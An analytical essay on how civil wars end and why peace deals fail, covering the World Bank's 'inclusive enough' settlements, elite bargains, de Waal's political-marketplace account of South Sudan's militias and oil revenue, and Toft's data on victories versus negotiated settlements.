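The World Bank's team also reviewed every civil war that was under way in 1989 or began later and had since ended, looking for signs that governments had deliberately included their former opponents. It counted anything from full power-sharing to a few strategic appointments as inclusion. Jones and colleagues write in their summary that, with one exception, only countries with an inclusive settlement avoided a relapse. But in the body of the paper, the exception concerns only wars that one side had won. After every such war except Angola's, either the winner included its opponents and the peace lasted, or it did not and war returned.

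The finding about victories is stronger than the claim that inclusion is necessary for peace, because it implies that inclusion was also sufficient. If inclusion is only necessary, many inclusive settlements may still fail. For settlements in general, Jones and colleagues attribute only the weaker claim to the World Bank.

Both claims depend on how little a government has to do to count as inclusive. Rwanda counted because the victorious Rwandan Patriotic Front had appointed Hutus to govern important provinces, but Castillejo described its settlement as narrow. Angola could also be counted as inclusive, since the defeated rebel movement, UNITA, held several ministries until 2008. Sri Lanka, where the government offered the defeated Tamil Tigers no share of power, is now a clearer exception. Two years after the government's victory, Jones and colleagues thought it was too early to judge, but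 the war has still not resumed.

The World Bank also commissioned a comparison of five countries that had emerged from civil war: Cambodia, Mozambique, Rwanda, South Africa and Vietnam. In each, a dominant party emerged and presented itself as inclusive or democratic while it strengthened its own control and rewarded its supporters. A settlement could therefore be "inclusive enough" even if one party held most of the power. A former rebel who governs a province in such a system has a post to lose if war resumes, but little protection if the ruling party decides to take that post away.

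Jones and colleagues called their findings preliminary and wrote that "to say that it is conclusive evidence would be overstatement". They took some confidence from Charles Call's parallel study of 15 recurrences, which had reached similar conclusions. But the two projects were not entirely separate, because Call was a fellow at Jones's research centre and contributed to the first phase of the paper by Jones and colleagues. Jones had also helped to draft the World Bank's report.

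A list of signatories can also make a settlement look more inclusive than it is. The Central African Republic held elections under United Nations observation in January 2011, and the last rebel force outside the peace process signed in August 2012, bringing the number of signatories to its highest point. *No Development without Peace* (2016) reports that the arrangement held for six months. In March 2013 a rebel alliance that included factions from earlier peace deals captured the capital, after accusing the government of failing to keep its promises.

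### Settlements, bargains and peace agreements

Cheng and colleagues studied 21 cases for the British government's Stabilisation Unit to explain why deals that look inclusive on paper can fail. Their study was the main output of *Elite Bargains and Political Deals* (2018), a project intended to help officials intervene more effectively in conflicts. They argue that the outcome depends on how the political settlement, the elite bargains that leaders make, and any peace agreement interact. A peace agreement here means a formal arrangement in which the warring parties regulate or resolve their dispute.

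The three can differ widely. Afghanistan is a clear case of misalignment. The 2001 Bonn Agreement gave the Taliban nothing, although they still had fighters and could raise money from drugs, smuggling and backers in the Middle East. In Tajikistan, the public agreement of 1997 rested on a private bargain in which commanders divided up control of the economy, including income from the drug trade. Malaya's communist insurgency of the 1950s faded without a peace agreement. The government gave land rights to the Chinese population, many of whom then saw more to gain from political pressure than from supporting the rebels.

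Cheng and colleagues' central claim, that benefits must match power, was closer to a starting assumption than a finding. They quote it from a 2010 paper by the economist Mushtaq Khan in setting out their framework, before they discuss the cases. They chose the cases to cover different periods, types of conflict and outcomes, not to compare matched bargains with mismatched ones. The case studies show how a mismatch could lead to war, but they can't show how often mismatched bargains survive.

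Their finding that no country moved straight from war to developmental peace depends less on this assumption. They found that leaders were more likely to capture the benefits of peace where wartime power structures survived. Where those structures broke down, reform was easier, but there was a greater risk that the new rules would leave powerful people with too little, as happened in South Sudan. In Nepal, party leaders kept postponing state reform and trials for wartime abuses because they preferred an unsettled arrangement to a painful compromise or another war. Still, an immediate transition is a demanding standard, since few countries of any kind have built an inclusive state within a few years.

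### Stability and elite capture in Guatemala

Guatemala's government and left-wing rebels ended a 36-year war in 1996. Cheng and colleagues trace the agreement partly to the growth of a business class that gave the state support beyond the army and large landowners, who had opposed concessions. The end of the Cold War had also made the United States less willing to back governments in the region.

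War did not return to Guatemala, but the benefits of peace went mainly to a small elite. The police and army resisted reforms and budget cuts, so plans for a new police force had little success. Members of the security forces formed alliances with organised criminals and kept using torture, rape and disappearances against political opponents. More people died violently in the years after the war than in the years before it ended. Concessions for mines, dams and export crops drove small farmers off their land. The poorest 40 per cent of the population lived on $1.50 a day in 2012, down from $1.60 a decade earlier.

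The coalition had become more inclusive by one measure, because new economic elites, some of them drug traffickers, had joined the army and the landowners in it. The people most able to wreck the agreement accepted it partly because they expected to benefit from it. Serious land and police reform would have helped more of the population but given the army and landowners a reason to resist.

Guatemala is a good example of the conflict between stability and reform, but it is weaker evidence that elite capture kept the peace. The rebels had only about 3,000 fighters when they disarmed, so they might have stayed at peace under many different terms. The army would have been the more serious threat to a fairer settlement.

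### Do shares have to match power?

A rebel group that has 40 per cent of a country's military power but receives 10 per cent of the political benefits has a reason to fight for more. If it has 10 per cent of the power and 40 per cent of the benefits, the government has a reason to take some of the benefits back. When the two shares are equal, at either 10 or 40 per cent, neither side has such a reason. A generous compromise could therefore lead to a lasting peace, but so could a crushing victory, because the defeated group has little power and receives few benefits.

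Thorsten Gromes and Florian Ranft built a dataset to test this, which they describe in *The dataset on post-civil war power and compromise, 1990-2012*. It covers the aftermath of 48 civil wars in 33 countries. Each of its 554 entries describes a government and a former rebel group in one year after the war. The data cover each side's troops, its other military resources and the territory it controlled, both at the end of the war and afterwards. They also record whether each side could still fight more than sporadically in the last weeks of the war. Gromes and Ranft then rated the scale of the compromise between the two sides. They explained and sourced every rating in a case history, so other researchers can check their judgements.

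Seventeen of the 48 wars had resumed by the end of 2012. Gromes and Ranft's first analysis suggested that war was more likely to return where the gap between power and compromise was larger. In his 2025 book, Gromes tested this in three ways:

1. He used survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of renewed war depends on conditions such as the size of the gap.
2. He used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome.
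3. He briefly examined five cases in which power and compromise had diverged.

The gap was only a partial explanation. It did not show whether victory or compromise is the better route to peace, because agreements and victories preserved peace equally well.

With only 17 renewed wars among the 48 cases, chance could make the connection look stronger or weaker than it is. If 24 cases had a wide gap and 11 of these returned to war, compared with six of the other 24, the rates would be 46 and 25 per cent. A difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time even if the gap and renewed war were unrelated.

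The political ratings may also miss some of what leaders receive. Cheng and colleagues count business opportunities and illegal income as benefits, along with public office. A Tajik commander with no ministry but a profitable smuggling route would look badly treated in a dataset that recorded only political compromise. Such errors would tend to make the connection between the gap and renewed war look weaker than it is. But a government that expects war may withdraw concessions first, which would make the connection look stronger than it is.

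Gromes also tested the claim that rebels will return to war whenever they are able to. Among 43 pairs of former enemies, he found that war did not always resume where it was feasible, although it was more likely where more of the conditions for fighting were present. The most important condition was that the two sides kept separate armed forces throughout the postwar period. Political inclusion helped explain why peace sometimes lasted anyway. This finding supports the World Bank's advice better than the result about matching shares does, because it concerns former enemies who could have fought and did not. It still rests on few cases and is open to the selection problem.

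### Defining "enough" in advance

If "inclusive enough" means only that a coalition was broad enough to keep the peace, the doctrine can never be wrong, because any settlement that lasts counts as inclusive enough and any that fails does not. Some of the World Bank's own examples come close to this. It treated the RUF's inclusion in Sierra Leone in 1999 as necessary to stop the fighting and the RUF's exclusion a year later as a sensible response to changed conditions, so it is hard to see what events would have counted against the advice.

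Colombia's later history also complicates the World Bank's judgement. The coalition that excluded the FARC in 2003 weakened the rebels, but the war continued. In 2016 a different government signed a peace agreement that guaranteed the FARC's new party ten seats in Congress for two terms. This can be read as evidence that exclusion worked, because it made the rebels negotiate on worse terms, or that it failed, because peace eventually required including them.

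Loose terms make the problem worse. Kelsall and vom Hau (2020) found many competing definitions of a political settlement. Jones and colleagues accept that the World Bank switched loosely between the inclusion of leaders and the participation of ordinary citizens, so a government could pass a test of inclusiveness under one meaning and fail it under the other.

Jones and colleagues left the question "how inclusive is inclusive enough?" open and proposed that analysts judge each country's risk of relapse separately. They also pointed out that a government can exclude more people if it is strong enough to defeat them or has peacekeepers to help. This is a useful reply to the charge of circularity because it suggests what to measure. A small group with no weapons and no foreign backer may be safe to leave out, whether or not that is fair, but a group with thousands of soldiers probably is not.

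Lindemann's emphasis on state jobs helps too, since researchers can count who holds them without knowing whether war will follow. In a proper test, researchers would rate each group's strength and its share of jobs and income soon after a war, predict which bargains were likely to fail, and wait to see which ones did. Gromes and Ranft's yearly ratings come closer to this than earlier case studies. But Gromes and Ranft compiled the ratings after the events, when they could already know which wars had resumed.

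### Women, followers and fixed quotas

A bargain among leaders can also fail the people they claim to represent. In 2006 Sudan's government and one faction of the Sudan Liberation Army signed the Darfur Peace Agreement under heavy international pressure. Cheng and colleagues attribute its quick collapse partly to the leaders' inability to impose it in the areas they governed. Even a deal that satisfies every important leader may leave other armed people with a reason to fight. In Afghanistan, most of the top leaders of the factions that had helped to defeat the Taliban received government posts, but many of their junior commanders got nothing and turned to militias or the drug trade.

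Women rarely command the armed groups that get seats in these negotiations. Cheng and colleagues argue that giving priority to armed leaders sidelines women and can reverse gains they made during a war, when some took on roles previously closed to them. The World Bank replied that women and civil society could broaden a coalition from outside. During Liberia's peace talks in 2003, women protesters barricaded the delegates in their meeting rooms, which led the mediators to set deadlines. The protest probably helped to secure an agreement, but influencing the timing of a deal doesn't give women a share in it.

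Somalia's "4.5 formula" is a fixed quota that gives each of four major clans an equal share of seats and the remaining clans half a share between them, or about 22 per cent for each major clan and 11 per cent for all the others combined. The formula reassures the major clans that no rival will take over, but it also gives politicians a reason to appeal to their own clan and makes it harder to organise across clans. Heaven, Rocha Menocal and colleagues (2022), in *From Elite Bargains to (More) Open and (More) Inclusive Politics*, add that settlements that share power by ethnic or religious identity neglect other kinds of exclusion, such as that of women.

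The British government commissioned the paper as a follow-up to the 2018 study. It uses "inclusive" for bargains that bring in other elites and "open" for those that bring in the wider population. It warns that inclusive bargains do not automatically lead to open ones, because new members of a coalition may simply join in the existing corruption. But the paper also partly defends elite bargains, because a coalition with many members gives reformers and outside donors more people to work with than one run by a single faction. It cites research that found multiparty coalitions to be less openly corrupt than single-party governments.

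They argue that a broader bargain also needs stronger rules. A few leaders who know each other may be able to settle disputes privately, but a large coalition needs institutions that make its members' behaviour predictable. This advice is hard to follow just after a war, when a country needs a broad coalition but its institutions are usually weak.

The case against quotas also depends on what would have happened without them. Northern Ireland's system has done little to integrate its two main communities, and its government has collapsed several times, but large-scale violence has not returned since 1998. Cheng and colleagues accept that the guarantees in such systems can make the move to democratic politics less frightening. If leaders would not have signed without those guarantees, ending the war may have required accepting some hardening of divisions.

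### Fewer new consociational deals

The most formal kind of inclusion is consociational power-sharing, in which the main communities govern together under guarantees such as reserved offices, vetoes and control over their own affairs. Bosnia's 1995 constitution created a presidency with one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb member. *The end of consociational power-sharing?* (2025) describes a wave of such agreements in the two decades after the Cold War and argues that it has since stopped. Supporters have recommended similar arrangements for Yemen, Syria and Ukraine, but without success.

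The article attributes the change to a less supportive international environment and more complex conflicts. Both explanations are plausible, since outside powers that support opposing sides are unlikely to press for the same constitution, and it is harder to divide offices among a dozen armed groups than between two or three communities. But the article describes the change in two different ways. It says that there have been no new consociations to end internal conflicts, and also that relatively few successful ones have appeared in 15 years. The second claim could mean that leaders sign fewer deals, that more deals fail, or both.

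Consociational deals may have become rare while other forms of power-sharing continued. South Sudan's 2018 agreement divided ministries among the government and several opposition groups, but it may not count as consociational because it was a deal among armed parties. It also shows that a guaranteed post can offer little security. Riek Machar returned as first vice-president in 2020, but the authorities put him under house arrest in March 2025 and charged him with treason that September.

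The World Bank's looser version of inclusion, which does not require quotas, still seems to influence diplomacy. After Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, Western governments called for an inclusive transition. In March 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, appointed a 23-member cabinet with one Alawite, one Christian, one Druze and one Kurdish minister, while his allies kept the most powerful ministries. The World Bank's team would probably have counted the four minority ministers as strategic appointments. Their inclusion did not prevent serious violence between government forces and Druze fighters that July.

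Mediators also continue to negotiate with armed groups that can disrupt a settlement. In 2025 the United States brokered an agreement between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, and Qatar mediated separate talks between Congo's government and the M23 rebels, who had captured two of the east's largest cities. This follows the doctrine's basic point that a deal must take account of those able to fight, though separate negotiations fall far short of the broad national coalitions that the World Bank described.

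Donors have less money to spend on encouraging such coalitions. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, and Britain, which paid for much of the research on elite bargains, announced it would cut aid to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027.

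## Peace bought with rents, and what happens when revenue falls

A ruler who brings armed rivals into government must keep paying them, and if the money runs short they may do better by fighting. Alex de Waal, a researcher who has advised African Union mediators in Sudan, calls this kind of system a political marketplace. *Introduction to the Political Marketplace for Policymakers* (De Waal, 2016) defines it as a system of government in which leaders compete with each other and trade their support for material rewards through personal deals. These deals override the formal rules.

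In this account, four things decide whether a ruler can hold a coalition together:

- The political budget is the money he can spend without accounting for it, most of which goes on buying loyalty. It may come from oil, foreign aid, security assistance or business donations.
- Other bidders, such as neighbouring governments, may offer the same commanders money or weapons.
- The price of loyalty is the going rate for a commander's or politician's support.
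- The ruler's skill lies in knowing what each supporter would accept and who else is making offers. De Waal thinks that leaders' mistakes may be the commonest cause of wars in such systems.

### Why the price rises more easily than it falls

Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year to spend on ten commanders and pays each of them $8 million. A neighbouring government then offers one of them $12 million. Matching that offer would cost the ruler an extra $4 million. But if the other nine hear of it and demand the same, the bill rises to $120 million, which the ruler cannot pay, even though the neighbour has not yet spent anything.

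Now suppose that nobody else is bidding, but the ruler's budget falls to $60 million. He could keep all ten commanders by paying each $6 million. But a commander who accepts the cut doesn't know whether the others have accepted too, or whether the ruler will cut his pay again once he has let some of his soldiers go. The ruler may find it easier to keep paying seven commanders $8 million each and drop the other three, who still have their soldiers. A fall in revenue can therefore lead to the kind of exclusion that Charles Call blamed for most of the renewed wars he studied.

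De Waal (2016) reported in *A Political Marketplace Analysis of South Sudan's 'Peace'* that the country's oil income had almost disappeared, but the price of loyalty had not fallen to match because the same armed leaders were still competing. Uncertainty also reduced the loyalty each payment could buy, since both sides expected to renegotiate soon.

Peace is hard to negotiate when money is short. The World Peace Foundation's *Making Peace in a Political Market* explains that when political funds grow faster than the price of loyalty, every party to a deal can gain. When funds shrink, one party's gain is another's loss, unless the signatories agree to unite against someone outside the deal.

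### Mutiny as a bid for a higher price

A commander who thinks he is worth more than he gets can mutiny. In *#PublicAuthority*, de Waal (2018) describes how the fighting opens a round of bargaining, in which the commander shows how much damage he can do and the government attacks him and his community to make him accept less. They usually settle when the government promotes him and puts his fighters on the army payroll. In South Sudan, General Peter Gatdet defected several times, and David Yau Yau led two rebellions in Jonglei state. A local chief told de Waal that the government "listens better to people doing bad things".

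The fighting reveals how strong each side is, as in the theory of private information, but it can also get out of control. Commanders in South Sudan recruited from their own ethnic groups, partly because relatives were less likely to revolt when their commander kept some of their pay. A quarrel over rank could therefore become a massacre of another group's civilians, followed by revenge that neither leader had planned. Each settlement also shows other commanders what they can gain by mutinying, as Mehler and Tull argued about offers of ministries.

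### How South Sudan bought off its militias

A 2005 peace agreement ended the war between Sudan's government and the southern rebels, the Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA). The agreement gave the south its own government, half the revenue from southern oil and a referendum on independence in 2011. De Waal (2014), in *When kleptocracy becomes insolvent*, cites a World Bank report that the rebels' finance office had managed around $100,000, while the ministry that replaced it managed more than $1.5 billion a year.

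The agreement did not settle what would happen to the many southern militias that Sudan's government had armed against the SPLA. Salva Kiir, who became the south's leader after John Garang died in 2005, feared that the government in Khartoum would hire them again to wreck the referendum. Instead of fighting the largest group, led by Paulino Matiep, he brought it into the SPLA through the Juba Agreement of January 2006. De Waal thinks this most likely prevented a civil war.

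Boswell and de Waal (2019) describe in *South Sudan* how the SPLA set its terms according to the threat each militia posed. Of 21 factions, only six gave up their separate organisation. Nine put on SPLA uniforms but kept their own units, and the other six remained independent. The most threatening militias could therefore get generous terms and still keep the forces they needed to demand more.

The SPLA had at most about 40,000 fighters in 2004. By 2011 it had about 240,000 people on its payroll, and another 90,000 police, prison warders and wildlife guards served as a reserve. Soon after the Juba Agreement, the southern parliament doubled a private's pay to $150 a month, twice what a private earned in Sudan's army. An SPLA private's pay later rose to $220.

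At that rate, paying 240,000 people as privates would have cost about $634 million a year, or three fifths of the $1,047 million the government spent on defence in 2011. Officers earned more, so the full wage bill would have been higher. At about $75 a month, the rate before the first increase, an army of 40,000 would have cost $36 million a year.

An SPLA audit found at least 40,000 "ghosts", soldiers who did not exist and whose pay went to their commanders. Boswell and de Waal put the share of ghosts as high as half. If half the privates were ghosts, commanders were collecting about $317 million a year in their names.

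The strategy worked for a time. A former head of Sudan's security service complained to de Waal that southern militias had become too expensive for Khartoum to hire. The referendum went ahead, almost 99 per cent of voters chose independence, and South Sudan became a separate country in July 2011. Its government was spending $350 per person a year, seven times as much as Ethiopia's, but little of this reached schools or clinics.

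### The oil shutdown and the war of 2013

South Sudan could export its oil only through a pipeline across Sudan, and the two governments had not agreed on a fee. South Sudan shipped oil for months without paying. In December 2011 Sudan began seizing the oil, and in January South Sudan's government ordered all production to stop. At a summit a week later, Kiir seemed ready to sign a compromise, but his chief negotiator, Pagan Amum, announced that the shutdown would go ahead. Amum had told de Waal that South Sudan's reserves would last eight months and that Sudan's government would fall before then.

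Sudan's government survived, and South Sudan had to find other money for its army:

| | 2011 | 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National output | $19.1 billion | $10.2 billion | −47% |
| Government spending | $3.27 billion | $2.79 billion | −15% |
| Defence spending | $1.05 billion | $0.96 billion | −8% |

An emergency budget was supposed to halve public spending, but the army ignored it. The government spent $2 billion of its reserves and borrowed an estimated $4.5 billion against future oil. Defence spending is only a rough guide to the price of loyalty, but these figures suggest that the price hardly fell when income collapsed. Oil production restarted in April 2013, on slightly worse terms than those Amum had rejected.

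By then, Amum, Vice President Riek Machar and Garang's widow, Rebecca Nyandeng, had all said they wanted to be president. De Waal argues that Kiir could no longer afford to buy them off. In July, Kiir dismissed Machar and most of the cabinet and appointed people who asked for less. Dismissing so many rivals at once also united them. Fighting began in the capital, Juba, on 15 December and split the army within two days. Many militiamen who had joined the army under the Juba Agreement went over to Machar.

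Oil had been flowing again for eight months when the war began, so the timing does not fit a simple account in which the money ran out and war followed. Debts and the new pipeline fees still limited what Kiir could spend. But the contest for the presidency might have led to war even if revenue had been high, since both men had armed followers in the capital and each had reason to fear a coup. De Waal's evidence comes largely from his own conversations with politicians, and nobody outside the government could check the size of Kiir's political budget.

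He began making this argument before the outcome was known. In 2010 he warned that the race to buy supporters might bankrupt Sudan's two ruling parties and make the country ungovernable. Days after the shutdown order, he published an article calling it a "doomsday machine".

### How the government survived on licences to tax and raid

Kiir's government survived the war and had largely defeated Machar's forces by 2020, even though it was short of oil money. This suggests that loyalty to it did not depend on that money. The World Bank estimated that income per person fell from $1,111 to less than $200 between 2014 and 2017. In 2020 the government expected about $30 million a month from oil, little more than half of what it would have needed just to pay its privates at the 2011 rate. In *Making Markets* (2023), the anthropologist Joshua Craze attributes the government's survival to a change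 in how it rewarded its supporters. Where it could no longer give them cash, it let them take money, land and cattle from the population.

In Unity state, the government hired militias from the Bul Nuer, a section of Machar's own ethnic group. Some of these militias had rebelled against the government before the war. In 2015 the militias raided the south of the state and drove off vast numbers of cattle. The raids rewarded the militias and destroyed the communities from which the opposition recruited.

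An official post could also be a licence to make money. Kiir replaced the country's ten states with 28 and later 32, which created thousands of jobs. A governor or county commissioner could tax traders and aid agencies, sell land and permit raids. In Western Bahr el Ghazal, Craze found that politicians had taken over land whose inhabitants had fled the fighting, built compounds on it and rented them to aid agencies for $2,000 to $10,000 a month.

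De Waal had already noticed this "license to plunder" in 2016, but he thought it would destroy the system because commanders would come to see looting as a right rather than a reward, and Kiir would lose control of them. He had seen this happen in the 1980s and 1990s, when many African rulers who ran short of money handed out similar licences and lost control of their countries.

Craze argues that the arrangement in South Sudan was more durable than one based on oil, because supporters who wanted more could take it from the population instead of demanding it from the treasury. Supporters licensed to do this also needed the government's protection. In Maiwut County, two opposition commanders competed for control of trade with Ethiopia. The government armed one of them, James Ochan Puot, in return for his defection in 2019. He controlled local taxes afterwards, but if he had turned against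 Kiir, the government could have backed his rival.

Kiir also had few competitors for the loyalty of armed men. Uganda sent troops to defend him, and Sudan gave the rebels little help and cut them off in 2016. Commanders therefore had nobody else to sell their loyalty to, and Craze notes that payments can fall a long way in such a market without anyone changing sides. De Waal's theory explains Kiir's survival better than his forecast did. He wrote in March 2016 that the best hope of lowering the price of loyalty was for Sudan and Uganda to manage political money together, but he expected them to keep competing.

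Craze's account shows that a ruler can survive a fall in revenue if he can make the population pay his supporters. But South Sudan's government still used oil money, some of it raised by selling oil before it was produced, to pay leaders in the capital and buy weapons. And licences were valuable only because the government could defend their holders. The 2006 bargain with Matiep's militias had also collapsed, and more than 380,000 people had died by 2020.

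### Peace deals without enough money

De Waal wrote in 2016 that no peace agreement in Sudan or South Sudan had been carried out without a growing budget. Kiir made three major deals with armed rivals inside South Sudan, under very different conditions:

| Deal | Government revenue | What it offered armed groups | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juba Agreement, 2006 | Rising fast | Army ranks and wages | Collapsed in December 2013 |
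| Peace agreement, 2015 | Collapsing | Posts and places in a future joint army | Collapsed in July 2016 |
| Peace agreement, 2018 | Low, with some oil already sold | More posts and places in a future joint army | Fighting escalated in early 2025 |

The 2015 agreement required each side to gather its fighters in camps before they joined a new army. Since nobody had counted the fighters, leaders could recruit more and promise them future wages. According to Boswell and de Waal, the number of armed groups aligned with Machar rose from three to 12. Machar returned to Juba in April 2016 with a heavily armed guard, and by July his men and Kiir's were fighting in the city.

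The 2018 agreement offered even more, with five vice-presidents, 35 ministers and 550 members of parliament, up from 400. The parties at first claimed to have more than a million fighters and bargained this down to a little over 300,000. Boswell and de Waal estimated that about 50,000 had actually been fighting, and warned that another round of recruitment could lead to another war.

Kiir avoided that outcome for several years by not paying for the joint army. Recruits left camps that had no food or water, and in 2020 some of Machar's generals defected to the government. Craze calls the agreement, in effect, a "negotiated surrender", because Machar's forces were already so weak when he signed it.

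Money alone therefore does not explain how long these deals lasted. The best-funded deal lasted longest, as de Waal would expect, but the 2018 deal held for years on a very small budget. Machar was much weaker in 2018 than in 2015, and he had lost Sudan's support. De Waal's generalisation still holds in a narrow sense, because the parties never carried out much of what they promised in 2018.

### How the 2018 bargain ended

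Sudan's civil war, which began in April 2023, threatened South Sudan's remaining oil revenue. In February 2024 the main export pipeline ruptured inside Sudan, and South Sudan lost most of its oil exports for about a year. Sudan allowed shipments to restart in January 2025.

Fighting between the government and the opposition escalated within weeks. In March a mostly Nuer militia attacked an army garrison at Nasir, in the north-east. The government blamed Machar and put him under house arrest. According to ABC News' *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027* (2026), he and seven others are on trial on charges including treason, murder and crimes against humanity, which they deny.

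The fighting in 2025, like that in 2013, followed a long loss of oil income but did not start when income was lowest. In 2013 it began eight months after production had restarted, and in 2025 it escalated within weeks of Sudan clearing the way for exports. Debts and unpaid wages built up during a shortage may make it harder for a ruler to keep partners even after income begins to recover. But two episodes in one country are not enough to establish this, and other explanations for Machar's removal are at least as plausible. His defeats had made him less dangerous to exclude, and Kiir was preparing for an election in which Machar would have been his main rival.

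Kiir then dismantled the rest of the bargain. Guyo Chepe Turi and Said Abdullahi of the Institute for Security Studies report in allAfrica's *South Sudan* (2026) that he replaced Machar's ministers with members of a friendly splinter group. In July 2026 he changed the 2018 agreement without the other signatories' consent, so that an election no longer had to wait for a census and a new constitution. On 22 September he dissolved the unity government and parliament and removed all the vice-presidents, according to Xinhua's *South Sudan president dissolves transitional gov't ahead of December elections* (2026). He remained president and appointed a caretaker cabinet.

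Before the dissolution, Machar's forces had allied with another rebel group, the National Salvation Front, and attacked government troops. Craze had reported that in 2020 the remains of Machar's army were helping the government fight that group. By September 2026, more than 2.5 million people had fled their homes but remained in the country. In November, the election commission moved the country's first national election from 22 December to 11 February 2027.

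Craze expected the elite's arrangement to last but remain violent, and thought that no opposition group was likely to threaten Kiir unless neighbouring states backed it. Kiir was still in power in November 2026. Craze has so far predicted Kiir's survival better than the survival of Kiir's bargain with Machar, which Craze already regarded as largely a fiction.

### Revenue shocks in Sudan and other countries

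Sudan lost oil income at the same time as South Sudan but did not break apart in the same way. It lost about three quarters of its oil production when the south became independent, and the shutdown also cut off its pipeline fees, but Omar al-Bashir stayed in power until 2019. He had a stronger security service than Kiir and far more experience managing rivals, and his government found new income in gold.

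The loss of oil may have had delayed effects. Bashir relied increasingly on the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that grew rich partly from gold. In 2019 its leader joined the army in removing him after months of protests that had begun over the price of bread. The two forces shared power and then went to war with each other in April 2023. That war began 12 years after the loss of oil, too long afterward to attribute it to that loss with any confidence, but the case shows that a skilled ruler can survive a severe shock for years.

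Sudan also had an earlier example in 1985, when peaceful demonstrations brought down President Jaafar Nimeiri, whose government had run out of money. De Waal notes that South Sudan had no civil society organisations strong enough to lead such protests. A government that runs out of money may therefore fall without splitting into warring armies, if the opposition can organise mass protests and the soldiers will not fight for the ruler.

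Cross-country statistics give little support to a general link between falling revenue and new wars. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (2014), the economists Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman found that shocks to the prices of countries' commodity exports had no clear effect on whether a new conflict broke out, even when the shocks were large and the country was already at high risk. Rising prices were weakly associated with shorter and less deadly wars.

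Bazzi and Blattman's finding counts against the claim that a fall in oil or mineral prices usually starts a war. It tests de Waal's argument less directly, because that argument concerns governments that depend on paying several armed partners. Bazzi and Blattman did not separate these governments from the rest, and many commodity exporters have only one army. A fall in export prices also need not reduce the political budget, because a ruler can borrow, cut public services or find another patron.

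De Waal's argument is hard to test in any country because political budgets are secret and the price of loyalty is not published. Spatz, Sarkar and de Waal (2021), in *The Political Marketplace*, accept that outsiders cannot measure this price precisely, but say that politicians can usually tell whether it is rising or falling. The explanation becomes circular, as with the World Bank's "inclusive enough", if researchers judge the price only after a war has started. They could instead record army wages, promotions and offers from neighbouring states each year.

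## Peace after military victory: how long it lasts and how repressive it is

Unlike a ruler who shares power with armed rivals, one who has defeated them doesn't have to keep satisfying them. Some researchers have argued that the most reliable way to end a civil war for good is for one side to win. Wars seem to resume somewhat less often after victories than after negotiated settlements, but victories and settlements usually end different kinds of war, and a lasting peace after a victory can still be very harsh on the losers.

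### The argument for letting one side win

The political scientist Harrison Wagner argued in 1993 that partners in a power-sharing government keep their own commanders, soldiers and supporters, so any of them can go back to war if the arrangement disappoints them. Military victory, he argued, destroys the losing side's organisation. Its former fighters may be as angry as before, but they would have to build a new army before they could fight again.

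Licklider (1995), in *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993*, studied 91 wars and found that peace broke down more often after negotiated settlements than after military victories, but only in wars over identity, such as those between ethnic or religious groups. In these wars, however, genocide was more likely after a victory. Licklider points out that this leaves outsiders who want to minimise violence with a dilemma.

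Luttwak (1999), in *Give War a Chance*, argued that war leads to peace once one side has won decisively or everyone is exhausted, and that ceasefires imposed from outside interrupt this process and give both sides time to rearm. Luttwak later accepted that several wars, including those in Angola and Sri Lanka, had gone on for decades without burning out, and replied that war ends itself only when it has used up the means and the will to fight. This condition seriously limits the argument, because Angola's rebels could fund their war by selling diamonds and Sri Lanka's by raising money from Tamils abroad. The governments won both wars, but only after 25 years or more.

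Toft (2010), in *Ending Civil Wars*, argues that it matters who wins because a lasting peace requires both a credible threat to punish anyone who returns to war and some benefit for those who don't. In this account, settlements offer plenty of benefits but little credible punishment. Governments that win can punish their opponents but tend to go on ruling as they did before. Rebels who win have an army that can punish, and they also have a reason to offer benefits, because they need to win approval at home and from foreign governments that dislike seeing other governments overthrown.

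### Toft's count of wars from 1940 to 2000

Toft counted only wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year and in which the stronger side suffered at least 5 per cent of the deaths. Toft treated a war as over if five years passed without violence.

| How the war ended | Wars | Resumed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory by either side | 81 | 10 | 12% |
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17% |
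| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31% |

The gap in failure rates between victories and settlements depends on very few wars. It is about 1.1 standard errors, so chance would produce a gap at least this big about a quarter of the time if victories and settlements were equally likely to fail. If two of the five failed settlements had held, the failure rates would have been 12 per cent for victories and 13 per cent for settlements. Government victories failed almost as often as settlements, so the evidence that peace lasts longer after victory comes mainly from the 33 wars that rebels won.

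Toft then used a regression to adjust for whether each war was about identity, whether it was about territory, how many people died in total and how many died each month. After these adjustments, a settlement raised the risk of renewed war by 27 percentage points compared with all other endings, and a victory lowered it by 24 points. The estimate for settlements is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, so it is much less likely than the raw gap to be due to chance.

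The gap probably widened because wars that ended in settlements had lasted longer, at 173 months on average compared with 66 months for wars that ended in victory. Toft's averages imply roughly 840 deaths a month in the settled wars and 1,800 in the wars that ended in victory. Wars with more deaths a month were more likely to resume, so the settled wars should have been relatively unlikely to resume, which makes their actual record stronger evidence against settlements.

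But the regression includes only about 19 renewed wars, a small number for a model with five explanatory variables. When Toft added income per head, the results for settlements and for rebel victories were no longer statistically significant. Toft attributes this to missing data, because more than half of the wars had no income figures. That may well be right, but it is still unclear whether the results would hold with complete data.

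Another problem is that victory itself may not cause the peace that follows. Rebels have to be well organised to defeat a government, and the same organisation may help them govern afterwards, as Toft accepts. A foreign government therefore could not expect the same results from helping a weak and divided rebel movement into power. Toft's main advice was to improve settlements by putting more effort into reforming armies and police forces, as El Salvador's agreement did, and to support a victory only if that failed.

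### Why the comparison may be unfair to settlements

Laurie Nathan, a researcher on mediation, challenged Toft's case against settlements in a 2011 exchange in the journal *International Security*. Toft had written that settlements had "proven largely ineffective", which is hard to reconcile with the article's finding that 18 of the 23 settlements held. A settlement with a 22 per cent chance of failing may be riskier than a victory, but it is still much more likely to last than to fail.

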